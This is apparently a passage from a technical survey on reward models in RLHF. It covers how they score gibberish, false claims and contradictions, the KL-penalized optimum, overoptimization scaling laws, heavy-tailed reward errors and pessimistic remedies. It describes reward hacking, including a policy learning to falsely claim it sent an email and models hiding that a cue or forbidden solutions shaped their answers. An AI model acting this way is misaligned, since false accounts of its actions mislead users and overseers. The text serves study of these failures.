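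Extreme scores can be far larger than typical ones. Suppose a score is the sum of 2,000 features, each of which contributes 1 or −1. In random text the contributions mostly cancel, so the total usually falls between −90 and 90. Text chosen so that every feature contributes 1 scores 2,000. A real reward model is not a simple sum, but it also combines many features, and an optimizer can look for inputs that make many of them raise the score at once.

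Kang and colleagues saw something similar in their digit classifier. When they altered images to mislead it, its outputs moved further from the best constant guess, even though the images were less like the training data than ordinary digits. Features throughout the network also grew instead of shrinking. Kang and colleagues suggest that the alterations aligned the features with the directions the weights respond to most strongly. Zhang and colleagues did not check for this effect inside their reward models, but the models' scores fit the same explanation.

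A low score for random text is weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimize. It shows how the model scores a typical unfamiliar input, but training pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring inputs it can find.

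## How models score text that describes impossible or contradictory outcomes

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, gibberish that described nothing outscored good answers. A fluent reply, however, can describe an event that could never happen. The proof that values on impossible events are harmless does not cover such a reply, because the policy can write it even though the event is impossible, and the reward model scores the text.

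### The text and the event it describes

When an assistant without an email tool writes "I've sent the email", training rewards the sentence. For a prompt p, the expected score is

J(π) = Σ π(x | p) · r(p, x),

where the sum runs over all replies x. The probability of the described event appears nowhere in this formula. Suppose the reward model gives 2 to "I've sent the email" and 1 to "I can't send email, but here is a draft". A policy that claims to have sent the email with probability q, and otherwise offers the draft, has an expected score of 1 + q, so it does best by always making the false claim. The locked Vault's value dropped out of the expected return, but a reward for reporting a visit to the Vault would stay in, because the system could write the report without leaving Start.

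The argument assumes that the policy can write the description, which is rarely in doubt. Without tools, the small open models that Tang and colleagues tested made false claims or empty promises in nearly half of their responses.

The argument also assumes that the reward model can't detect whether the event happened. A model given the record of tool calls could learn to score the false report lower. Detecting a contradiction doesn't require that record, because the evidence is in the text itself.

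The most doubtful assumption is that a description scores well because the event it describes would be good. Reward models are trained on judgements of replies, and the quality of a reply does not depend on whether its subject is good or bad. An accurate summary of an earthquake report is a good reply, while an invented cure for a disease is a bad one. An ideal reward model would therefore score the text rather than the event. A real one may score a false report above the honest alternative simply because it fails to detect the falsehood, and it does harm whenever this happens.

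Some reward models react to false statements. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tracks how the score from a model based on Qwen3-32B changes over the course of answers to an easy question, "What is the capital of Italy?" "Rome" alone scored highest. Adding "also known as The Eternal City" lowered the score at first, but the score partly recovered by the end of the phrase. Adding "also known as The City of Love", or "GA" for the US state of Georgia, also lowered the score.

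Whether a score reflects the value of a described event can depend on the prompt. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on scenarios from ETHICS, a set of moral test items. In the utilitarianism part, the task is to identify the more pleasant of two scenarios. When each scenario appeared as the reply to a fixed yes/no question, the models' accuracy was between 0.417 and 0.585, close to guessing. With a different template, it was between 0.693 and 0.787.

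### Removing or swapping the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models that estimate whether a worked solution to a maths problem is correct. The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each question, altered the input and measured how much the score changed. Deleting the question changed the score least. Pairing the solution with a different question changed it more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones generally changed it most.

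The reward models also selected the best of several solutions. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on four maths tests. "Outcome" models score only the finished solution, while "process" models score each step.

| Solver and reward model | No selection | Question intact | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork 1.5B process model, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
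| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork 7B process model, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-3.1 8B outcome model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-3.1 8B process model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

(For the wrong question in the second row, the paper prints an average of 64.7, but the four test scores beside it average 64.5.)

The table only partly supports Xu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models reward a solution's internal consistency more than its success in solving the problem. A worked solution usually repeats the question's numbers and states the quantity to be found, so a reward model can often infer a missing question. Even so, deleting the question reduced the Llama outcome model's 10.4-point gain from selection by 3 points. Substituting the wrong question eliminated the gain for both Llama reward models, so their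 scores must depend on the question.

General-purpose reward models also score a reply much lower when it is paired with the wrong prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to score replies from HelpSteer2, a set of rated conversations, each under its own prompt and under four others chosen at random. It also tested prompts that asked for something different but related. The table gives the average drop in score, in standard deviations of the original scores, and how often a reply scored higher under its own prompt than under all four random ones, which would happen 20% of the time by chance.

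| Reward model | Drop, random prompt | Own prompt wins | Drop, related prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 99% | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 98% | 2.55 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 1.09 | 88% | 1.08 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 3.65 | 99% | 1.90 |
| URM-8B | 3.25 | 99% | 2.16 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 94% | 1.77 |

The first three models learned from comparisons, which leave each prompt with its own free constant, so the fitting formula doesn't force a reply to score lower under the wrong prompt. These constants cancel in an average over random swaps, so the drops must come from the match between prompt and reply. In a control that supports this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every reply with the same polite stock sentence, and the original prompt won only 19% to 21% of the time.

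Developers can also train reward models to favor replies that match the prompt's intent. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to recover that intent from the reply, and used the network's error as an extra signal in training the reward model. The method still worked when they rewrote replies to drift mildly off topic.

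### Prompts with a false premise

A prompt can describe something impossible, as in "Which of Italy's two capital cities is older?" A good reply corrects the mistake, but a fluent answer that accepts it may look more helpful.

Some developers build the correction into their instructions or training data. The scoring guide for the language model judge in *Libra* (2025) includes a check for whether the instruction rests on a false premise. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) covers a related case, legal questions that the supplied documents cannot answer, and its rules rank abstaining above any attempt at an answer. The method produced 3,600 comparisons from 100 questions, each with six versions of the retrieved material, and kept the 1,220 that had a clear winner.

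*PRMBench* (Song, Su et al., 2025) measured something close to this by testing whether process reward models could find the faulty steps after GPT-4o inserted errors into correct solutions to maths problems. In the category where solutions lacked a necessary condition or relied on a mistaken one, fourteen open process reward models averaged 54.4 out of 100 and the best of them scored 60.9, while people scored 81.6. However, the faulty premise was in the solution, and the question usually made sense. Prompts whose premises contradict each other appear to be untested.

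### Replies that contradict themselves

Another PRMBench category covers contradictions, with 758 solutions in which one step conflicts with another. The open process reward models averaged 58.1 and the best scored 71.1, while people scored 85.0. Open language models prompted to act as critics averaged slightly higher than the reward models, at 61.2.

These scores are close to the 61.5 that the process reward models averaged on steps that contradict established facts. Contradictions are hard to separate from ordinary mistakes, because a step that conflicts with a correct solution is usually wrong as well. A model can give it a low score for being wrong without detecting the conflict. A test that isolates contradiction would need statements that are each acceptable on their own but cannot all be true.

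*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) directly asks a judge model whether a document contradicts itself or whether a chain of reasoning is logically inconsistent. A single reward score mixes logical consistency with length, tone, relevance and everything else that affects people's choices. It seems to be unknown how an ordinary chat reward model would score "The meeting took place and did not take place" compared with either half of the sentence.

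### Claims about what the system did

Both replies in a comparison can make false claims about what the assistant can do. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge whole sequences of actions, includes cases where no available tool suits the request. In one example, a user worried about severe weather talks to an assistant whose tools search for wallpapers and draw on a canvas. Both replies admit that the assistant has no tool for weather alerts, but then claim that it can check the weather with other tools. The preferred reply wins only because the rejected one also asks which website the user would like, which implies that the assistant can browse. A reward model trained on this pair would learn which false claim is worse, but nothing directly about how either compares with an honest refusal.

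Other experiments concern accounts of how a model reached its answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) used a prompt that included a maths book with solutions and told the model not to use them. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B write three replies to each of 200 problems, varying whether the reply was correct and whether it admitted using the solutions. They scored the replies with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Without the ban in the prompt, correct replies scored high whether or not they admitted using the solutions, but with the ban, the admission affected the score. The reward model had no information about whether the model had used the solutions, so a model that used them without admitting it would have escaped any penalty.

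*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used GPT-4o as the reward model to compare pairs of replies from reasoning models that had changed their answer because of a cue in the prompt. Both replies in a pair gave the same final answer, but only one mentioned the cue. GPT-4o preferred the reply that left it out in 63% of pairs from a Gemini model and 71% from a Qwen model. The reply that mentions the cue honestly shows that it influenced the answer, which may look like a failure to follow instructions. Length may also account for some of GPT-4o's preference, because the reply that left out the cue was the shorter one in 69% of the Gemini pairs and 82% of the Qwen pairs.

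### Utilities fitted to forced choices

GPT-4o had no special training as a reward model in that experiment. But developers build rewards from the judgements of ordinary language models, so those models' preferences between descriptions of the world matter.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, including a devastating asteroid impact and a 10% fall in global poverty. Each prompt listed options A and B with the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models could answer only with a letter, so they had to choose even when an outcome was impossible for them, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's.

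For most experiments they asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time. With variances of 2, that falls to 69%. The Bradley–Terry formula works similarly but has no separate variance for each outcome.

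Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more decisively and that the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. On open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

They also built 20 small scenarios in which one state leads to another with some probability, and tested whether a model valued the early states as steps towards the later ones. Larger models generally did when the probabilities were realistic, but not when they were unrealistic, for example when working hard made a promotion less likely. The values seem to depend on how events usually follow one another, so they may be a poor guide to worlds where events follow different patterns.

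*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, but it reports a gap between these utilities and how the models behave. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing a reward model's scores with a language model's own values, so none of these results shows directly how a reward model would score the same descriptions.

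### Wording, order and the missing option

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that superficial changes to a survey altered the answers of five language models. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted the results by more than the standard deviation between countries in human surveys. The paper also repeated an experiment from *Utility Engineering* in which GPT-4o appeared to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When GPT-4o was also given a neutral option, it valued lives equally across countries.

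Mazeika and colleagues had tested for some of these problems. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different phrasings, typing errors and different option labels. The correlations also held when a long software-engineering task came before the question. Models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for, which the researchers interpret as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow it. Averaging over both orders of the options turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which improved the fitted utilities' predictions of held-out choices.

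That is a reasonable defence against the charge that order effects make the utilities meaningless. It is a weaker answer to the objection about the neutral option, because a 50–50 split looks the same whether a model is indifferent or has no preference. Models also choose neutral options often. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences, they gave one of those answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

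Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) raise a different objection in *Incoherent Values?*, that a utility can fit a fixed list of choices and still fail on new ones. They took 100 statements from the same collection and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared each version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, using both orders equally often. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same statement.

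Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these seven-step series passed. The models could usually tell which version of a statement was better, picking it 97.3% of the time when two versions were compared directly. Coherence did not rise steadily with model size. The small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% of the time without reasoning, and 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6% with reasoning.

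A series fails the test if it dips even once, however slightly, although most series did rise overall. A series that stays flat passes, even though the model's scores don't reflect any of the improvements. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, passed 80.1% of the time, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curve as notably flat.

None of the sample outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues print is contradictory, and no study seems to have tested a language model on an outright contradiction in this way. The method would still assign a contradiction a utility. A model restricted to answering "A" or "B" would have to choose even if one option was a meeting that both took place and did not, and fitting those choices would give that option's utility a mean and a variance.

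## How training a language model reaches badly estimated outputs

Whether a reward model's score for a strange reply matters depends on how likely the policy was to write that reply before training, how far the score exceeds those of ordinary replies, and how strongly the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. One formula combines these factors for a policy trained to the exact optimum. Real training falls short of that optimum in some ways and overshoots it in others, so experiments are needed alongside the formula.

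### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training chooses a probability π(x) for each reply x so as to maximise

Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π_ref(x)),

with the probabilities summing to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for handling such a constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(x) is zero:

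r(x) − β(log(π(x) / π_ref(x)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(x) gives

π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), this is the only maximiser. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists had derived it for KL costs by 2007, long before researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

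For any two replies x and y, Z cancels:

π*(x) / π*(y) = (π_ref(x) / π_ref(y)) · exp((r(x) − r(y)) / β).

After training, the odds between two replies equal their odds under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap between their scores. Comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant, which cancels in this gap. A large β keeps the factor near 1. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring replies that the reference model can produce.

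If a reply has a reference probability of zero, its score doesn't matter, just as the locked Vault's value didn't. The reply's probability stays at zero because any increase would make the KL penalty infinite. Language models don't rule out any reply completely, however. The softmax function in the final layer gives every possible reply a positive probability, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

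*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this fact to prove that the optimum also gives every reply a positive probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs. That conclusion is too strong, because a policy can produce a single reply almost every time and still give every other reply a tiny positive probability, such as 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

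### What a lead of 26 points can buy

The optimized gibberish scored about 26 points above good answers on a leading reward model. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model is a billion times less likely to write some strange reply than a good answer. A 26-point lead multiplies the strange reply's probability relative to the good answer by e²⁶, or about 2 × 10¹¹, so at the optimum the strange reply is about 200 times more likely than the good one.

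The result is very different for a long string of unlikely tokens. Natural logarithms of probabilities are measured in nats. A reply that is one nat less likely has its probability divided by e, about 2.72, and one that is ten nats less likely has it divided by about 22,000. If each token of a 2,048-token string is 10 nats less likely than the matching token of a good answer, the whole string is 20,480 nats less likely, and a lead of 26 points at β = 1 offsets only 26 of them.

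| Odd reply with a lead of 26 points | Odds under the reference model | Odds at the optimum, β = 1 | Odds at the optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 10⁻⁹ | About 200 to 1 in favour | About 10¹⁰⁴ to 1 in favour |
| 2,048 tokens, each 10 nats less likely | e^(−20,480), about 10⁻⁸⁸⁹⁴ | About 10⁻⁸⁸⁸³ | About 10⁻⁸⁷⁸¹ |

Cutting β to 0.1 turns the lead into 260 nats. That makes the first reply overwhelmingly dominant but barely helps the second, which would need a β below about 0.0013. At 10 nats per token, a lead of 26 offsets the improbability of two or three strange tokens when β = 1 and of 26 when β = 0.1. The lead can therefore offset a short strange fragment inside an otherwise normal reply much more easily than a full page of strange text.

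These figures are for single strings, but the same formula applies to a whole class of replies with the same lead if we use the class's total reference probability. At β = 1, high-scoring gibberish would come to outnumber good answers if the reference model wrote any of it more often than about once for every 200 billion good answers. At β = 0.1, the threshold is about once for every 10¹¹³. Nobody could draw enough samples to show that a model stays below either rate.

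### Why training does not follow the formula

The optimum depends on every possible reply, but a training run can learn only from replies that the policy produces. Training raises the probability of sampled replies that score better than expected and lowers that of the others. Ackermann and colleagues trained their summarization models on up to 300,000 samples. If a reply's probability stayed at one in a billion throughout, a run of that size would have a 0.03% chance of sampling it even once. Training would almost certainly never find such a reply, even though the formula for the optimum favors it far more than any other.

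The probabilities of outputs change during training, however. Proximal policy optimization limits each update relative to a recent version of the policy, not to the reference model. The policy can therefore move far from the reference model in small steps if each step raises the score. For example, if replies with two bulleted lists score slightly higher than replies with one, and replies with three score higher still, the policy can eventually produce a reply made almost entirely of lists, even though the reference model would never have produced such a reply. No such series of steps leads to a string of gibberish that scores high when similar strings score low.

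*Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the reply, while developers apply a KL penalty of β(log π − log π_ref) to each token. Making each of 100 tokens ten times more likely than under the reference model adds about 230β to the penalty, so the penalty for a change that runs through the whole reply grows with the reply's length.

Some developers leave the penalty out. The exact optimum is then simply the reply with the highest score, and the reference model matters only as the place where training starts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the difference in a mathematical model of training with noisy rewards. When the noise is bad enough to favour bad replies, training without a penalty drives the share of good replies to zero. Any positive β prevents this, but for small β the remaining share of good replies is only about

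(β/c) · log(c/β),

where c measures how hard the faulty reward pushes. If β is a hundredth of c, good replies make up about 5% of the output. If it is a thousandth, they make up 0.7%.

A weak penalty (a small β) can also make the policy narrower than the formula implies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for all others. As β shrinks, the ideal policy keeps all the valid outputs in their original proportions. A real network usually can't represent that distribution exactly, but it can easily learn to produce the same valid output every time, and a small β pushes it to do so. The policy can therefore collapse in practice, even though the positive-probability proof seemed to rule this out.

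### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment on overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the scores the gold model gave the resulting replies.

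They used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy alone, draws n replies from it and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold scores fitted

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
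- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Under the first formula the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance.

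In this experiment, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the initial policy but not the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other runs, though they warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that with an ordinary reward model, policies trained with the penalty did much better than those trained without it. The two results are compatible. If the gold score depends only on how far the policy has moved, a policy that the penalty stops near the peak gold score will still do better than one that keeps moving after the score starts to fall.

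Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) left open how it would appear in such methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

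How far a developer can safely optimize depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different replies are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

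σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof relies on the fact that in this model, a comparison reveals nothing about replies outside it. The expected true reward of an unjudged reply is just the average, whatever score the reward model gives it, so moving towards such replies cannot help. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), a larger KL budget no longer raises the limit. The best budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

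Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gold score rose in line with √(log M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would increase the gain by only about 40%. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, they do not distinguish √(log M) from plain log M, which fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The tests used only best-of-n and a reweighting of the reference model's own samples, so the results are not evidence about text that a policy learns to write during training.

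### A judge's score of 72% and a stricter judge's 28%

Many developers now have a language model grade replies against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, instead of training a reward model on comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with this kind of reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with a small model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge. Every 20 steps, they gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 difficult health questions from a separate benchmark and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers.

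The scores from the training judge and the stricter judge rose together at first. The stricter judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stricter judge's score fell much further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%.

A judge that was too harsh by a constant amount would lower the whole curve, but would not make it turn down while the other curve kept rising. A judge whose harshness depended on the style of the answers could do that, and Yang and colleagues do not treat the stricter judge's verdicts as ground truth. Their breakdown by criterion supports the view that quality fell. On the medical questions at step 600, the training judge accepted and the stricter judge rejected 41.5% of the criteria, while the reverse happened on only 2.5%.

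One remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stricter judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The peak scores hardly changed, so the benefit came from a slower decline. Nearly all of these settings had only one training run, so the two-point gain on medicine could be partly chance.

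### When the reward model's errors have heavy tails

The optimum formula works only if the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's replies is finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when that average is infinite. It treats the score as true quality plus an error and considers how often the error is extreme. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−kt), and light-tailed otherwise.

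Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores of the reference model's replies are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high expected score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They construct it by moving a small probability, c/t, onto replies that score above t. This raises the expected score by about c or more, while the KL penalty shrinks as t grows. The table shows the results for c = 10, first with a heavy tail, where a fraction 1/t³ of replies score above t, then with a light tail, where the fraction is e^(−t).

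| Threshold t | Probability moved | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | About 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | About 10 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains at least 10 points for almost no penalty by giving an absurdly overrated reply once in 100,000 times. Otherwise it behaves like the reference model, so its true quality is no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on how the training proceeds.

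If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, lowering β raises the optimal policy's true quality without bound.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with two open reward models and 16,000 replies from Llama 2 7B-chat with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random tokens were somewhat ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring strings of 133 tokens, and the best one they found had a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama 2, or about −10 nats per token. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and an expected gain of about 0.026 points, which is worthwhile only if β is below about 0.002. A stronger search might find better strings. A reward model with a limited input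 length has a highest score, so it can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but its scores can behave that way over the range that training explores.

Light-tailed errors alone don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, and they give an example in which it does. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the reward model is exact for very good and very bad replies. For middling replies, with quality between −1 and 1, its errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. A reply that scores above 6 is then more than a million times more likely to be a middling reply with a large positive error than one whose true quality is above 6. Selecting ever higher scores brings average quality back to zero, even though every error is light-tailed and the reward model is right on average at each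 level of quality.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. The order-2 version is

D₂ = log Σ π(x)² / π_ref(x).

KL divergence averages the logarithms of the increases in probability, so a huge increase for a rare reply adds little to it. D₂ averages the increases themselves and then takes the logarithm. For the two heavy-tailed policies in the table, D₂ is about 11.5 and 18.4, so the penalty now rises as the trick becomes more extreme.

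Their theorem limits the expected reward at a fixed Rényi divergence when the reward's tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scaling, for some positive θ. When θ is below 1, this condition allows heavy tails, though not ones as heavy as 1/t³. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that search for high-scoring tokens, higher-order penalties reduced extreme scores and kept the proxy closer to the gold score than a KL penalty did. These tests show that the penalties work when the problem is present, but they don't show that ordinary reward models have the problem.

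### Refitting the reward model as the policy moves

Ackermann and colleagues attribute overoptimization to a mismatch between the replies used to fit the reward model and the replies it later scores. When a network cannot reproduce human preferences exactly, fitting concentrates its errors on replies that the initial policy rarely produces. Training the policy then makes those replies more common. Unlimited comparisons of the initial policy's replies would not solve this, because the reward model that best fits them differs from the one that best fits the trained policy's replies.

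Their remedy reuses the old comparisons with new weights. A comparison between a winner w and a loser l gets the weight

π(w) π(l) / (π₁(w) π₁(l)),

where π₁ is the initial policy and π the current one. If the current policy is twice as likely to write the winner and three times as likely to write the loser, the comparison counts six times. After refitting the reward model, they continue training the policy and measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the initial one.

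In a summarization task with Pythia 1B, a small language model, as the policy, a gold model rated 62.9% of the summaries better than the reference summaries after standard training, and 73.6% after two refits, averaged over three runs. On a chatbot task, the gains were about three to four points.

It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. The ratios vary enormously for replies of any length, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A comparison that should count e¹⁰⁰ times as much as another then counts only 1.1 times as much. In a single run of each variant, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, moving the reference point of the KL penalty without refitting won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference point therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain. Lowering β alone did not match the full method.

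Reweighting also cannot add judgements that nobody made, just as it cannot add a missing action to a robot's log. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update part of the reward model at every training step, using the policy's internal activations as an extra input. This raised win rates on a chatbot benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 points. The method takes its new training pairs from the replies that the reward model scores highest and lowest, so a reply that the reward model overrates can enter the new data as the preferred reply.

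### Strange text or ordinary text

Most of the evidence suggests that the damage comes from readable replies with a feature that the reward model overrates, rather than from text unlike anything people write. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the exploitation of surface features, such as length, flattery, politeness and formatting, the most common form of the problem. Huang and colleagues list length, markdown formatting, emojis and certain short word sequences as exploited features. In the rubric experiment, the replies from late in training were readable but poor. They consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late answer to a science question ran to the length limit.

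Best-of-n sampling provides more direct evidence, because it selects only from replies the initial policy already writes. The gold score still fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With n in the tens of thousands, some of the selected replies may have been odd, but an ordinary language model produced all of them without any training on the reward.

Under the optimum formula, small errors on ordinary text can have large effects. Ackermann and colleagues used β = 0.05 by default. Suppose the reference model writes a padded answer one hundredth as often as a concise one, and the reward model overrates the padded answer by half a point. The factor exp(0.5/0.05) is about 22,000, so at the optimum the padded answer is about 220 times as likely as the concise one. It is also common enough for training to sample it in the first few hundred replies. At the same β, a 26-point lead provides only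 520 of the 20,480 nats that the 2,048-token string needs.

Length explains only part of overoptimization. The 2024 study of direct methods found that smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference model, relied more on length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

No study appears to have measured how much of the loss in quality comes from strange replies and how much from ordinary ones. The usual graphs cannot show this because they plot quality against average KL divergence. An average of 10 nats could mean that every reply has become 10 nats more likely than under the reference model, or that one reply in a hundred has become 1,000 nats more likely while the rest have hardly changed. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to report each reply's probability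 under the reference model and its true quality.

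## Giving low values on purpose to what the data do not cover

A KL penalty keeps a policy near its starting point, whether or not the reward model scores the replies there correctly. Developers can also change the reward model's scores. Comparisons don't determine the value of an outcome they don't cover, so a developer can choose that value, and pessimism means choosing a low one.

### A charge for leaving the data

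Let c(s, a) be 1 if action a in state s never appears in the data, and 0 if it does. A pessimistic learner maximizes

J(π) − λ · Σ d(s, a) · c(s, a),

where d(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, and λ is the charge for each uncovered step. Setting λ to zero gives back the ordinary objective. Like a mask, the charge has no effect on unreachable states, so pessimism matters only for uncovered steps that some policy could take.

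Suppose a robot's log contains only the action "forward" at a doorway, worth 5, but its network values the untried action "spin" at 50. Subtracting a penalty of 100 lowers the value of "spin" to −50, so the robot goes forward. If "spin" really were worth 50, the robot would get 45 less by going forward. Some algorithms use a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the step appears in the data, so the penalty for a step recorded 100 times is a tenth of the penalty for one recorded once.

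The data support −50 no better than they support 50, but the two errors have different consequences for a system that picks the highest value. Suppose a known action is worth 5 and 1,000 untried actions are worth nothing, and the network's estimates for the untried ones have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The chance that at least one estimate exceeds 5 is about 99.8%, and the system then picks a worthless action. Underestimates, however large, do no harm here, because they matter only when the untried action is better than every known one.

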